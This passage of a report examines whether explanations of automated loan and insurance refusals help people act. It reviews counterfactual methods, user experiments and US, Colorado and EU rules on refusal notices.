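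Retraining with only a new random seed is also a mild change. A real lender would add data on newer borrowers, perhaps during a recession, and might change the features or the threshold. The test also does not cover the effect König and colleagues studied, in which applicants who follow the advice change the data by doing so.

### Whether the real outcome follows

Advice can also change a model's prediction without improving the real outcome. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, studied this problem in insurance, where a customer wants to know how to lower a premium. The paper's models predict an amount rather than a category, so the advice aims to bring the prediction below a target.

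The paper requires a recommendation to be actionable, valid (the model's prediction reaches the target) and reliable (the *actual* outcome is likely to reach the target too). A recommendation can be actionable and valid without being reliable. Suppose a model has seen few houses of a certain type and badly underestimates their losses. Advice to make a house more like them would be valid and perhaps actionable, but the losses would not fall as predicted.

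To test reliability, Fernandes Machado and Huang use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a range around each new prediction:

1. Set aside some past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compare the model's predictions for these cases with what really happened.
3. Make the range wide enough to contain the actual outcome for at least 80% of new cases from the same population, with wider ranges where outcomes are harder to predict.
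4. Accept a recommendation only if the top of its range is at or below the target.

One application uses 57,832 flood claims from Florida. The model predicts the loss ratio, the damage divided by the insured value. Customers can change three of the model's eleven features: whether the building is elevated, what kind of basement it has, and where they keep the contents. One customer keeps everything on the lowest floor of a building that has no basement and isn't elevated. The predicted loss ratio is 0.46, and the target is a 10% reduction, to about 0.41.

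| Change | Predicted loss ratio | Top of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some contents upstairs | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Elevate the building and add a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Moving some contents upstairs is cheap and cuts the prediction from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper limit of the range is 0.56, which is above both the target and the original prediction. None of the four changes passes the test. Flood losses vary so much that Fernandes Machado and Huang had to use a weaker version, which picks the recommendations with the lowest upper limits and offers no guarantee.

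The weaker version favours the last two rows. It's hard to see why a finished basement would protect a house from flooding. Perhaps houses with one have higher insured values, so the same damage is a smaller share of the value. The paper acknowledges that the method does not check whether a change *causes* lower losses. The model also predicts less benefit from elevating a house than from moving its contents. Fernandes Machado and Huang find this hard to believe and attribute it to the small share of elevated buildings in the data (14%). Another possible reason is that the data include only houses with flood damage, so the model cannot learn from elevated houses that stayed dry.

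The second application uses 98,058 synthetic car-insurance policies, built to resemble data from a Canadian programme that tracked people's driving. Customers can change their rush-hour driving, hard acceleration and hard braking. For one high-risk driver, the model predicts 0.22 claims a year, and the target is 0.20. Giving up hard acceleration lowers the prediction to 0.18, but the top of its range is 0.35, above the target. Giving up hard braking as well lowers the prediction to 0.12 and the top of the range to 0.24, which is still too high. Giving up hard braking and all rush-hour driving meets the target, with a prediction of 0.10 and a range that reaches 0.20.

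Fernandes Machado and Huang ran four counterfactual programs on 1,000 drivers, and only between 0.23% and 3.78% of each program's recommendations passed the test. At 95% confidence, no program had more than 1.1% of its recommendations pass. The recommendations that passed changed an average of 2.69 of the three features, compared with 1.40 for recommendations made without the test.

Over 96% of the advice failed the test, but that doesn't mean all of it was false. Counterfactual programs look for the smallest change that reaches the target, so they tend to stop just below it, with no room for error. The range also has to allow for luck, since a careful driver can still crash. In the example, giving up hard acceleration lowered the top of the range from 0.39 to 0.35, so the driver's risk may have fallen even though the recommendation failed the test.

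Passing the test doesn't prove that a recommendation will work, either. The guarantee is that at most 20% of the population both have an accepted profile and miss the target. If half the population have accepted profiles, at least 60% of that half will meet the target (1 − 0.2/0.5). If only a fifth do, all of them could miss it. The guarantee is also for people drawn at random from the population, whereas a counterfactual program picks profiles with low predictions. Fernandes Machado and Huang therefore describe their test as a way to screen out doubtful recommendations, not to certify any one of them.

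### What benchmark data cannot show

In these experiments, the researchers changed numbers in a record and ran the model again, rather than having people follow the advice. This shows how the model responds, but not whether a person could make the change, how long it would take or what else would happen in the meantime. The insurance study comes closest to testing real outcomes, but it compares the customer with other people who already have the recommended profile.

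The refusals are also hypothetical. The Give Me Some Credit data describe people who already had loans, because a dataset can record repayment only for someone who borrowed. Applicants whom real lenders turned down may have fewer options than these borrowers, which would make the audit's floors too low. The floors could also be too high where the audit treated as fixed something that people can change, such as the size of a loan.

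The researchers trained the classifiers and generated the explanations themselves. A lender that uses SHAP or LIME may also group related features, write its own reason codes or restrict its model so that a higher income never counts against anyone. The audit can show that the standard methods fail on public data, but the failure rate for real lenders' letters could be quite different. To measure that rate, a lender would have to record what it told each refused applicant, what the applicant then changed and how the next application went.

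## Experiments with people

Researchers without access to such records have instead shown volunteers invented refusals with explanations and measured their reactions. Even these tests are uncommon. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods involved users and 7% compared methods with one another.

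In some experiments, people rate explanations. Others test what people understand, what they plan to do or whether they would follow the explanation's advice. The explanation people prefer is often not the one that helps them most, so it matters which of these an experiment measured.

### Ratings

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had turned them down for a home loan. Participants read the five refusal letters in random order:

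- a letter with no reason;
- two letters with a bare reason, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient monthly income;
- two letters with advice, which promised a higher chance of approval for anyone who raised their income by 10% or asked for 10% less money.

After each letter, participants rated the bank and its decision on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below come from the study's statistical models.

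| Rating | No reason | Bare reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is actionable | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| The decision is fair | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| The bank explained itself adequately | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| The procedure is sound | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| The bank is attractive | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

Most of the improvement came from getting any reason at all. A reason without advice raised the fairness rating by about 0.9 points, and adding advice raised it by another 0.3. People rated the reasons without advice slightly above the midpoint for actionability, presumably because people can guess what to do about a low income or bank balance.

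Langer and Valera expected people to find it easier to borrow less than to earn more. Participants did rate the advice to borrow less as more actionable, at 3.94 compared with 3.55 for the advice to earn more. But it did not improve fairness ratings by a statistically significant amount, and it lowered the bank's attractiveness rating from 3.20 to 3.00. In hindsight, Langer and Valera think this makes sense, because people ask for a certain amount of money for a reason.

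The actionability ratings are evidence against treating the size of a loan as immutable, as Cheon and colleagues did in the German data.

A mistake in the study weakens the comparison between bare reasons and advice. One of the bare reasons should have been the loan amount, but participants saw an old version of the letter that gave the bank balance instead. The two columns therefore differ in the features they mention as well as in whether they offer advice. The letters with advice also contain more information. Langer and Valera accept that people may have liked these letters because they understood the decision better, not because they could act on it.

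Every letter listed age among the facts the software had used, but none gave age or any other immutable feature as the reason. The study therefore compares ways of explaining features that people can change, at least in principle.

### Telling people what to do

A bank can also recommend an action. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, use the term "directive explanation" for a counterfactual that comes with a recommended action. For someone with too much debt, a generic directive might be to reduce their total debt, and a specific one might be to pay off their car loan.

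Fifty-four people played loan officers and decided how to explain a lender's decisions to 15 customers, nine of whom it had refused. For each customer, they ranked a plain counterfactual, a generic directive and a specific directive. The specific directive came first in 49% of the rankings, the generic one in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. The researchers padded the plain counterfactuals to the same length as the directives, so length doesn't explain the preference.

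Advice about income was much less popular. One customer, Evan, earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000 to get his loan. His directives were to find a second job, change jobs or get a promotion. Many participants found this condescending or impolite, and one pointed out that getting a better job is "easier said than done". Many technical papers treat income as actionable, but people may resent being told to raise it.

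Plain counterfactuals also did well when the lender had *approved* the loan. One participant liked an explanation that told a customer how many past defaults she had and how many would have changed the decision. The customer cannot undo a default, but knowing the limit could help her stay below it. An explanation based on an irreversible feature may therefore still be useful if the person can stop that feature from getting worse.

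The study's main weakness is that participants chose explanations for other people. A refused applicant might care less about politeness and more about whether the advice works, which the study did not test. The researchers wrote the directives by hand, using common tips from financial websites.

### A questionnaire for actionability

Researchers often decide for themselves which explanations are actionable. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes asking the recipients, using a questionnaire with seven statements for them to rate. The paper defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. The right-hand column below gives plausible answers for an explanation that the study did not test: "We refused you because you are over 60."

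| The information… | "Because you are over 60" |
|---|---|
| is clear and easy to understand | Yes |
| helps me understand the reasons for the decision | Yes |
| is relevant to my personal circumstances | Yes |
| is socially appropriate | Probably not |
| lets me identify and correct misunderstandings about my situation | Yes, if the lender has the wrong date of birth |
| lets me identify at least one feasible action | No |
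| lets me break an action down into steps | No |

An explanation that people can't act on could therefore score well on four of the seven statements. This is a good reason to analyse each statement separately, as the study does, rather than combine the ratings into one score. Only the last two statements measure actionability as the study defines it.

To validate the questionnaire, the researchers ran two studies with 165 people in total. Each person considered either loan decisions or predictions that an employee would resign. In the first study, participants saw pairs of explanations and picked the more actionable one, without being given a definition of "actionable". They favoured directives over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over prototypes, which are typical cases from the data. In the second study, other participants rated the same explanations with the questionnaire.

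For loans, the ratings of directives and prototypes differed significantly on all seven statements. Directives scored significantly higher than counterfactuals on only two statements for loans (understanding the reasons and breaking actions into steps) and one for employees (breaking actions into steps). For loans, counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than prototypes for helping people identify a feasible action. Only about 40 people rated each set of scenarios, so the study could have missed modest differences.

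Singh and colleagues stress that the tool measures *perceived* actionability. The applicant over 60 with low savings might rate the savings rule as highly actionable, even though following it would not get them the loan.

### Understanding

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether people can use a counterfactual to work out what a classifier will do. They compared two types of counterfactual for loan refusals. A point gives one value for each feature, such as an income of $854. A range gives a lower and an upper limit, such as $412 to $1,013. The ranges resemble LORE's counterfactual rules, but they came from a program that guarantees approval for every profile within all the ranges.

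The 252 participants each saw one type of counterfactual, as a table, a sentence or a diagram. They answered 12 questions of three kinds:

- Which of these changes is most likely to get the application approved?
- Will the classifier approve this new application?
- Which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a refusal?

People given ranges answered an average of 9.24 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those given points. They also felt they understood the system better, scoring 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49. Using diagrams instead of sentences had no clear effect on understanding, but people took about six minutes to answer with diagrams and eight with sentences.

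In their written comments, 45 of the 125 people given points said they judged an application by how close it was to the point. This method can fail because the classifier may refuse a profile near the point and approve one farther away. People given ranges more often checked whether each value fell inside the limits.

The experiment somewhat favours ranges, because they contain information that points lack, such as which feature is close to its limit. But applicants need this information outside the laboratory too. Someone with a target income of $854 is unlikely to earn exactly that, and will want to know whether $900 is also acceptable.

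People who understood what would lead to approval were not always satisfied. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the classifier required particular values, especially when the requirement was odd, such as a *larger* loan. A few wondered whether the lender was predatory. The audit by Cheon and colleagues showed that a letter with advice to earn less could also be accurate, but many people might not believe it.

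VanNostrand and colleagues left out demographic features because people cannot act on them. Their results therefore show how to explain what someone could do to get approved, but not whether people can recognise when nothing they could do would work.

### Making a plan

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked participants to play career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. A classifier decided whom to hire based on each student's rating, from zero to five stars, in each of four skills. Participants saw an explanation of the refusal, then planned the student's next three semesters by choosing up to four courses from a timetable. Each course added one star to one skill.

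The students were short of money and risked eviction, so they needed to reapply as soon as possible. The classifier had no information about this or the timetable. This design follows up on the theoretical criticism that counterfactuals ignore circumstances missing from the data. Participants earned five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters, the fastest possible, and one cent for one that took three.

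In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual or a list of reason codes. The counterfactual gave a set of star ratings that would have got the student hired. The reason codes gave the three most important skills in order, but not how many stars the student needed.

The timetables also varied. On an "aligned" timetable, a student could take all the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. On a "misaligned" one, those courses took three semesters, although a different plan would have taken two. The second experiment used a bar chart of how much each skill mattered instead of the counterfactual, and the third used two counterfactuals. The third also added a "semi-aligned" timetable, on which only one of the two counterfactuals took three semesters.

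| Experiment | Explanation | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 |
| | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 |
| 2 (100 people) | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 |
| | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
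| | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 |

People shown a single counterfactual were not significantly more likely to succeed than people shown reason codes. On misaligned timetables, their plans took much longer. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, and the average with the counterfactual was 2.90, so roughly nine in ten of those plans took three semesters, compared with about half with reason codes. The effect size was 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. On aligned timetables, plans made with the counterfactual were slightly faster, with a medium effect size of 0.38.

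The bar chart gave people more information than the reason codes but didn't help them. Showing people two counterfactuals raised the success rate by nearly 16 percentage points (a large effect, 0.51). These people also succeeded faster than those given reason codes when one of the counterfactuals fitted the timetable. When neither did, almost everyone who succeeded took three semesters, and the disadvantage was larger than in the first experiment (0.75).

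The participants' comments help explain the difference. Most people given a counterfactual copied it closely, even when this meant a long wait. On misaligned timetables, the college did not offer the most important skill in the first semester. Many people given reason codes noticed this and concentrated on the next skills on the list.

In these experiments, the closest thing to a feature that someone cannot change was a course that started too late. When people were given several reasons, they could skip the one they couldn't act on and try another. A single counterfactual did not encourage this. A refusal letter that lists age along with savings and income might help an applicant in the same way, if changing the other features is enough to change the decision. A letter that lists only immutable features would give the applicant nothing to try.

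However, the task suited reason codes unusually well. More stars in any skill always helped, so participants knew which way to change each skill, and the codes ranked the skills by the classifier's true weights. In practice, the lists may come from SHAP or LIME, and Cheon and colleagues found that many of those lists name no feature that would help. Upadhyay and colleagues also designed the misaligned timetables to make the counterfactuals slow, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

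The average speeds also leave out plans that failed. In the third experiment, reason codes led to faster plans on misaligned timetables, but people who used them failed more often. A student who had time to wait might prefer the two counterfactuals.

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, even when it was a bar chart that gave them no advantage. They praised counterfactuals for being specific. Asking only for opinions would therefore have been misleading about which explanation helped the students most.

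### Willingness to act

Most counterfactual programs look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, on the assumption that people prefer it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job and working hours. Two weeks later, they learned that an AI system had rejected them, and each received five plans for getting approved.

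The researchers had secretly decided to reject everyone. Under their rule, nobody could borrow more than a quarter of their income. To make the plans, they took profiles of people who earned enough to qualify and listed how these differed from the participant's. They left out income to keep it from dominating every plan, so the plans recommended changes that had no direct bearing on the decision, such as working from home for longer.

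Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the rejection and how willing they would be to carry it out. Ratings of reasonableness had no detectable relationship with the number or size of the changes. Willingness to carry out a plan fell as the plans grew, then levelled off beyond a certain size.

Some participants distrusted small plans. One person, whose plan was to increase their teleworking from under two hours a day to between two and four, gave it the lowest possible rating as an explanation because the two profiles were "almost same". Others found drastic plans convincing. One gave the highest rating to a plan with ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, because the other person's career was so different.

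The person who doubted the teleworking plan was right, because the real obstacle was income. The drastic plans were no more accurate, but they gave people a believable explanation of why they had failed. One participant, shown another ten-change plan, wrote, "I realize how much I'm not enough." The first rating therefore measures a plan's persuasiveness rather than its accuracy.

Choudhury and colleagues studied how people choose between plans, starting with a pilot in which 20 participants each chose between two plans for 20 refused loan applications. Participants chose the plan with the smaller total change about 64% of the time, and the one that changed fewer features about 69% of the time.

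The researchers had also tried to improve on total change by giving each feature a weight for how hard it is to change. The cost of a plan was then

*w*₁ × (change in feature 1 ÷ its range) + *w*₂ × (change in feature 2 ÷ its range) + …

Suppose one plan raises income by 10% of its range and another cuts the loan by 15% of its range. With equal weights, the income plan requires the smaller change. If income has a weight of 2 and the loan a weight of 1, the weighted changes are 0.20 and 0.15, so the loan plan has the smaller weighted change.

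One set of weights did not suit everyone. Participants chose the plan with the lower weighted cost only 36% of the time. One person said they would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than borrow less, a preference the researchers' weights did not reflect.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between plans, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights. In the second, they chose the plan with the lower personal cost over one with a smaller total change 80.2% of the time. Whether the numbers were round made no difference.

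The interviewers also gradually increased one change in a plan until the participant rejected it. One person refused any plan with a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. These comments support the case for methods that take personal limits into account.

Choudhury and colleagues combine the two findings in a model in which people first reject any plan that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest personal cost. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4%). This is weak support, because a sample of 32 is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 93%, and the choices came from the same interviews that inspired the model.

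Every plan the participants chose between was also designed to work. In practice, people may choose a plan that is within their limits but fails over one that would succeed but is outside their limits. Both this study and Tominaga's asked people what they would do, and saying you would get a degree or wait years for a better credit score is easier than doing it.

### Changeable against unchangeable features

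None of these seven studies set out to compare explanations based on changeable features with those based on unchangeable ones. Tominaga and colleagues excluded features such as gender and birthplace, reasoning that plans to change them are always unactionable. VanNostrand and colleagues gave a similar reason. Both groups therefore assumed part of the claim that this comparison would test.

| Study | People | Role | Closest thing to an unchangeable feature |
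|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and Valera | 138 | Applicant | Age, listed in every letter but never as the reason |
| Singh and colleagues (2021) | 54 | Loan officer | Past defaults |
| Singh and colleagues (2024) | 165 | Applicant or supervisor | Age, in the profiles of employees |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | 252 | Applicant | None |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | 302 in three experiments | Career counsellor | Courses that start too late |
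| Tominaga and colleagues | 362 | Applicant, with their own details | Changes that participants called impossible |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 20, then 41 | Applicant | Changes beyond a person's own limits |

Tominaga and colleagues came closest to having data on whether people accept an explanation that they cannot act on. They asked participants whether each plan included a change that was impossible for them. Of 1,810 plans, 72 did, and they removed these before the analysis. The ratings of those plans could have helped answer the question, though 72 would be a small sample.

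Kirfel and Liefgreen examine the difference between actionable and non-actionable counterfactuals in a 2021 workshop paper, *What If (and How ...)?* They conclude, in the paper's subtitle, that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations. However, people can get good results from explanations they dislike, as the participants who planned courses did.

The experiments also provide little evidence about people with no recourse. In the course-planning task, every student could get the internship, and VanNostrand and colleagues chose only refusals for which they had a valid counterfactual. Neither study could therefore test whether an explanation based on age stops people from wasting effort, which would be the main benefit of such an explanation for the applicant over 60 with low savings. A test would need to include some applicants whom the classifier will always refuse,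 and to count giving up as the right answer for them.

### Imagined refusals

Nobody in these experiments lost a real loan or job. Tominaga and colleagues made their refusal more realistic than most by recruiting people who wanted a car loan, using the applicants' own details and making them wait for the decision, but the loan was still imaginary. In the course-planning experiments, participants who chose a slow plan lost only four cents, although the student in the scenario risked eviction.

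It is hard to tell which way using paid participants with invented profiles biases the results. Langer and Valera suggest that advice may matter more to people after a real refusal, when they need to decide what to do next. Real applicants also know things about themselves that an invented profile leaves out, so they may be better at spotting advice they can't use. But someone who urgently needs money may have less time to study an explanation than a participant who is paid to read it.

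Langer and Valera also warn that people may react especially badly if they follow a bank's advice and the bank refuses them again. Their letters promised only "a higher chance of approval". Participants rated the letters without reapplying, so the higher fairness ratings for advice came from people who had not found out whether it worked.

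## What the law requires a refusal notice to say

The law restricts what lenders can put in a refusal letter, whereas the researchers who ran those experiments could choose freely. But none of the main rules in the United States or the European Union requires lenders to give reasons that the applicant can act on, and US law sometimes requires them to give a reason that nobody could act on.

### The actual reasons, useful or not

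The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending. Since 1976 it has also entitled people to know why a lender refused them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives three examples of helpful reasons: a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt. Congress evidently wanted the reasons to be useful, but an applicant can do little about the first two except wait.

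Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, contains the detailed rules and calls a refusal an "adverse action" and the letter an "adverse action notice." According to the CFPB's current examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can either include its principal reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing internal standards or a failing score is not enough.

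The official commentary on this part of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, settles most of what matters here:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender really considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
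- It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.
- No set number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

If a lender automatically refuses an applicant because of a single fact, the commentary also requires the lender to disclose that fact. One of the examples is that the applicant is a minor, which a 17-year-old can't do anything about.

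The "how or why" rule can leave an applicant without guidance even when the reason is something they can change. One applicant in the lending audit could get a loan only by earning *less*, but a notice that just said "monthly income" would apparently comply.

### How a lender picks its reasons

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons, and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

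Here is a made-up scorecard with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Most this applicant could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 20 | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 34 | 44 | 50 |
| Time at address | 20 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 101 | 110 | 100 |

The first method puts repayment record at the top, with a shortfall of 22 points, and income second, with 14. The second method reverses the order, with shortfalls of 24 for income and 18 for repayment record. A notice that gives two reasons would list the same two under either method.

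Acting on either reason would not get this applicant a loan. They can't change their repayment record, and even the highest income score would bring them only to 90. To pass, they would need the highest scores for both income and time at address, which isn't on the notice. The methods measure how the applicant compares with other people, which can be quite different from what the applicant could do to get approved.

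SHAP has the same limitation. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, if the comparison group is all applicants, each feature's SHAP score is the applicant's points minus the average, which is the second method's shortfall with the sign reversed. A lender could therefore send a SHAP list that includes nothing helpful and still be using a method the commentary approves. It is harder to tell whether SHAP gives "substantially similar" results for a complicated classifier, since the commentary assumes that each factor has its own score.

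### The reasons on the model form

The regulation comes with sample notices, which the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* sets out. The longest checklist, Form C-1, has 23 reasons and a space for others. The form doesn't sort them by whether an applicant could change them, but they fall roughly into four groups:

| What the applicant could do | Reasons on the form |
|---|---|
| Supply or correct information (7) | Incomplete application; too few credit references; wrong type of references; references, employment, income or residence that the lender could not verify |
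| Change their circumstances or the request (5) | Income too low for the amount requested; too much debt for their income; temporary or irregular employment; temporary residence; insufficient collateral |
| Mostly wait (5) | Length of employment; length of residence; no credit file; limited credit experience; number of recent inquiries on the credit report |
| Little, if the record is correct (6) | Poor record with this lender; late or unpaid debts to others; collection action or judgment; garnishment (deductions from pay to cover a debt); foreclosure or repossession; bankruptcy |

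Some of these reasons could be classified differently. Someone with no credit file has to open an account before waiting will help, and an applicant can pay off a debt that is still overdue.

None of the 23 reasons is strictly immutable, as a birthplace is, but eleven depend mainly on the passage of time or on something that has already happened. Even these usually expire, because US credit-reporting law generally requires bankruptcies to be removed from credit reports after ten years and most other negative information after seven, but that is little help to someone who needs a car this month.

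The most helpful reason on the list may be "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because it suggests that the applicant could try earning more or borrowing less. The sample letter for credit scoring, Form C-3, is less helpful. One of its four reasons is "type of occupation", which an applicant could change only by starting a different career.

A lender must state its actual reason for a refusal, not just tick the closest one on a form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". The more specific reason also helps applicants, who might otherwise collect references that the lender would ignore.

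### Age

ECOA bars lenders from discriminating by age, race, religion, sex and several other grounds. Age is the only one of these that a lender may still score directly. The CFPB's manual allows this if the scoring system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", and if the lender doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Lenders that rely on a loan officer's judgement may use age only to assess something relevant, such as whether the applicant's income will fall at retirement, or to favour an elderly applicant.

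The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), the official restatement of the regulation, defines "elderly" as 62 or older. A lender must count an elderly applicant's age at least as favourably as it counts that of any younger age group, even if its own data suggest that older borrowers repay less often.

Younger applicants don't get this protection. A statistically sound system can take points off a 22-year-old for their age, and if that is a principal reason for refusing them, the notice has to say so. This requirement makes more sense if the purpose of a notice is to show applicants what the lender did than if it is to guide them.

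The lender in the earlier example refuses everyone aged 60 or over but approves younger people with savings of 60,000. In the US, this policy would be illegal for applicants aged 62 or over. A notice that gave such an applicant's age as the reason would be evidence that the lender had broken the law, while one that gave only low savings would hide the violation.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

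The CFPB once had two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, both addressed as guidance to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender couldn't lawfully use an algorithm if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders that use AI against relying on the sample checklist when it doesn't contain the real reason. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an acceptable reason. This false reason is more actionable than the true one, since the applicant could ask for a smaller loan, but the algorithm might then refuse them again because of their profession.

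The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew 67 documents, including all 16 circulars numbered from 2022-01 to 2024-06. The Bureau's acting leadership wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and was also cutting back enforcement. The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", pending a review.

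The effect on what a notice must contain is probably small. The circulars interpreted duties that come from the Act and the regulation, and the commentary still requires a notice to give the actual reasons. The rule against ticking the nearest box is in Appendix C itself. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) likewise argue that companies must still follow the underlying law or risk private lawsuits, and that courts can still find the old guidance persuasive. Applicants have mainly lost a regulator that was publicly committed to applying the rules to AI.

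The CFPB may have issued a newer circular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, under which lenders that use machine learning remain responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders. The circular is not among the recent actions in the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* or in its *Recent updates*, though that log may not cover circulars. Liput's description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this could be a mix-up. Until the Bureau's own text turns up, it's safer to assume that no CFPB circular on this subject is in force.

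In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking criterion that harmed a protected group much more than others, even if the lender didn't mean to discriminate. The Bureau now says ECOA doesn't recognise this kind of liability. A lender still has to disclose a reason such as "type of occupation", but under the amended regulation an applicant who thinks the criterion disadvantages women, for example, can't win a claim by showing only that effect.

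Regulators still worry about such criteria. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

The other rule, issued in May, removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Those data would have covered only businesses and would not have shown what applicants did next, but they would have provided some of the missing evidence about what real lenders tell people.

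### Colorado

Some states have their own rules. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that covers lending, employment, housing and other important decisions. Under the original version, a company that used a high-risk AI system to make an adverse decision had to disclose the principal reasons for it, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. That version did not require the reasons to be things the person could change.

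The legislature has since amended the law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so people whom a lender refuses after that date can't rely on the 2024 wording. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The law can therefore affect people who already have a loan as well as applicants.

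### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the use of personal data in general, not just in lending. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

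Lawyers argued for years about how much information that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

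In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

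The court also came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It said that telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficiently clear. An explanation such as "If you had earned $50,000, the classifier would have approved you" seems to fit this description well. It gives the direction and size of the change, both of which a US lender can leave out.

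But this is an example of what a national court could accept, and companies may explain their decisions in other ways. The court also didn't limit the example to data that people can change, so "You would have got the contract if you were ten years older" fits too. The judgment ties the explanation to the right to contest a decision, and a person may have good grounds to contest one that depended on their age.

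Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment and people's right to information on credit scoring.

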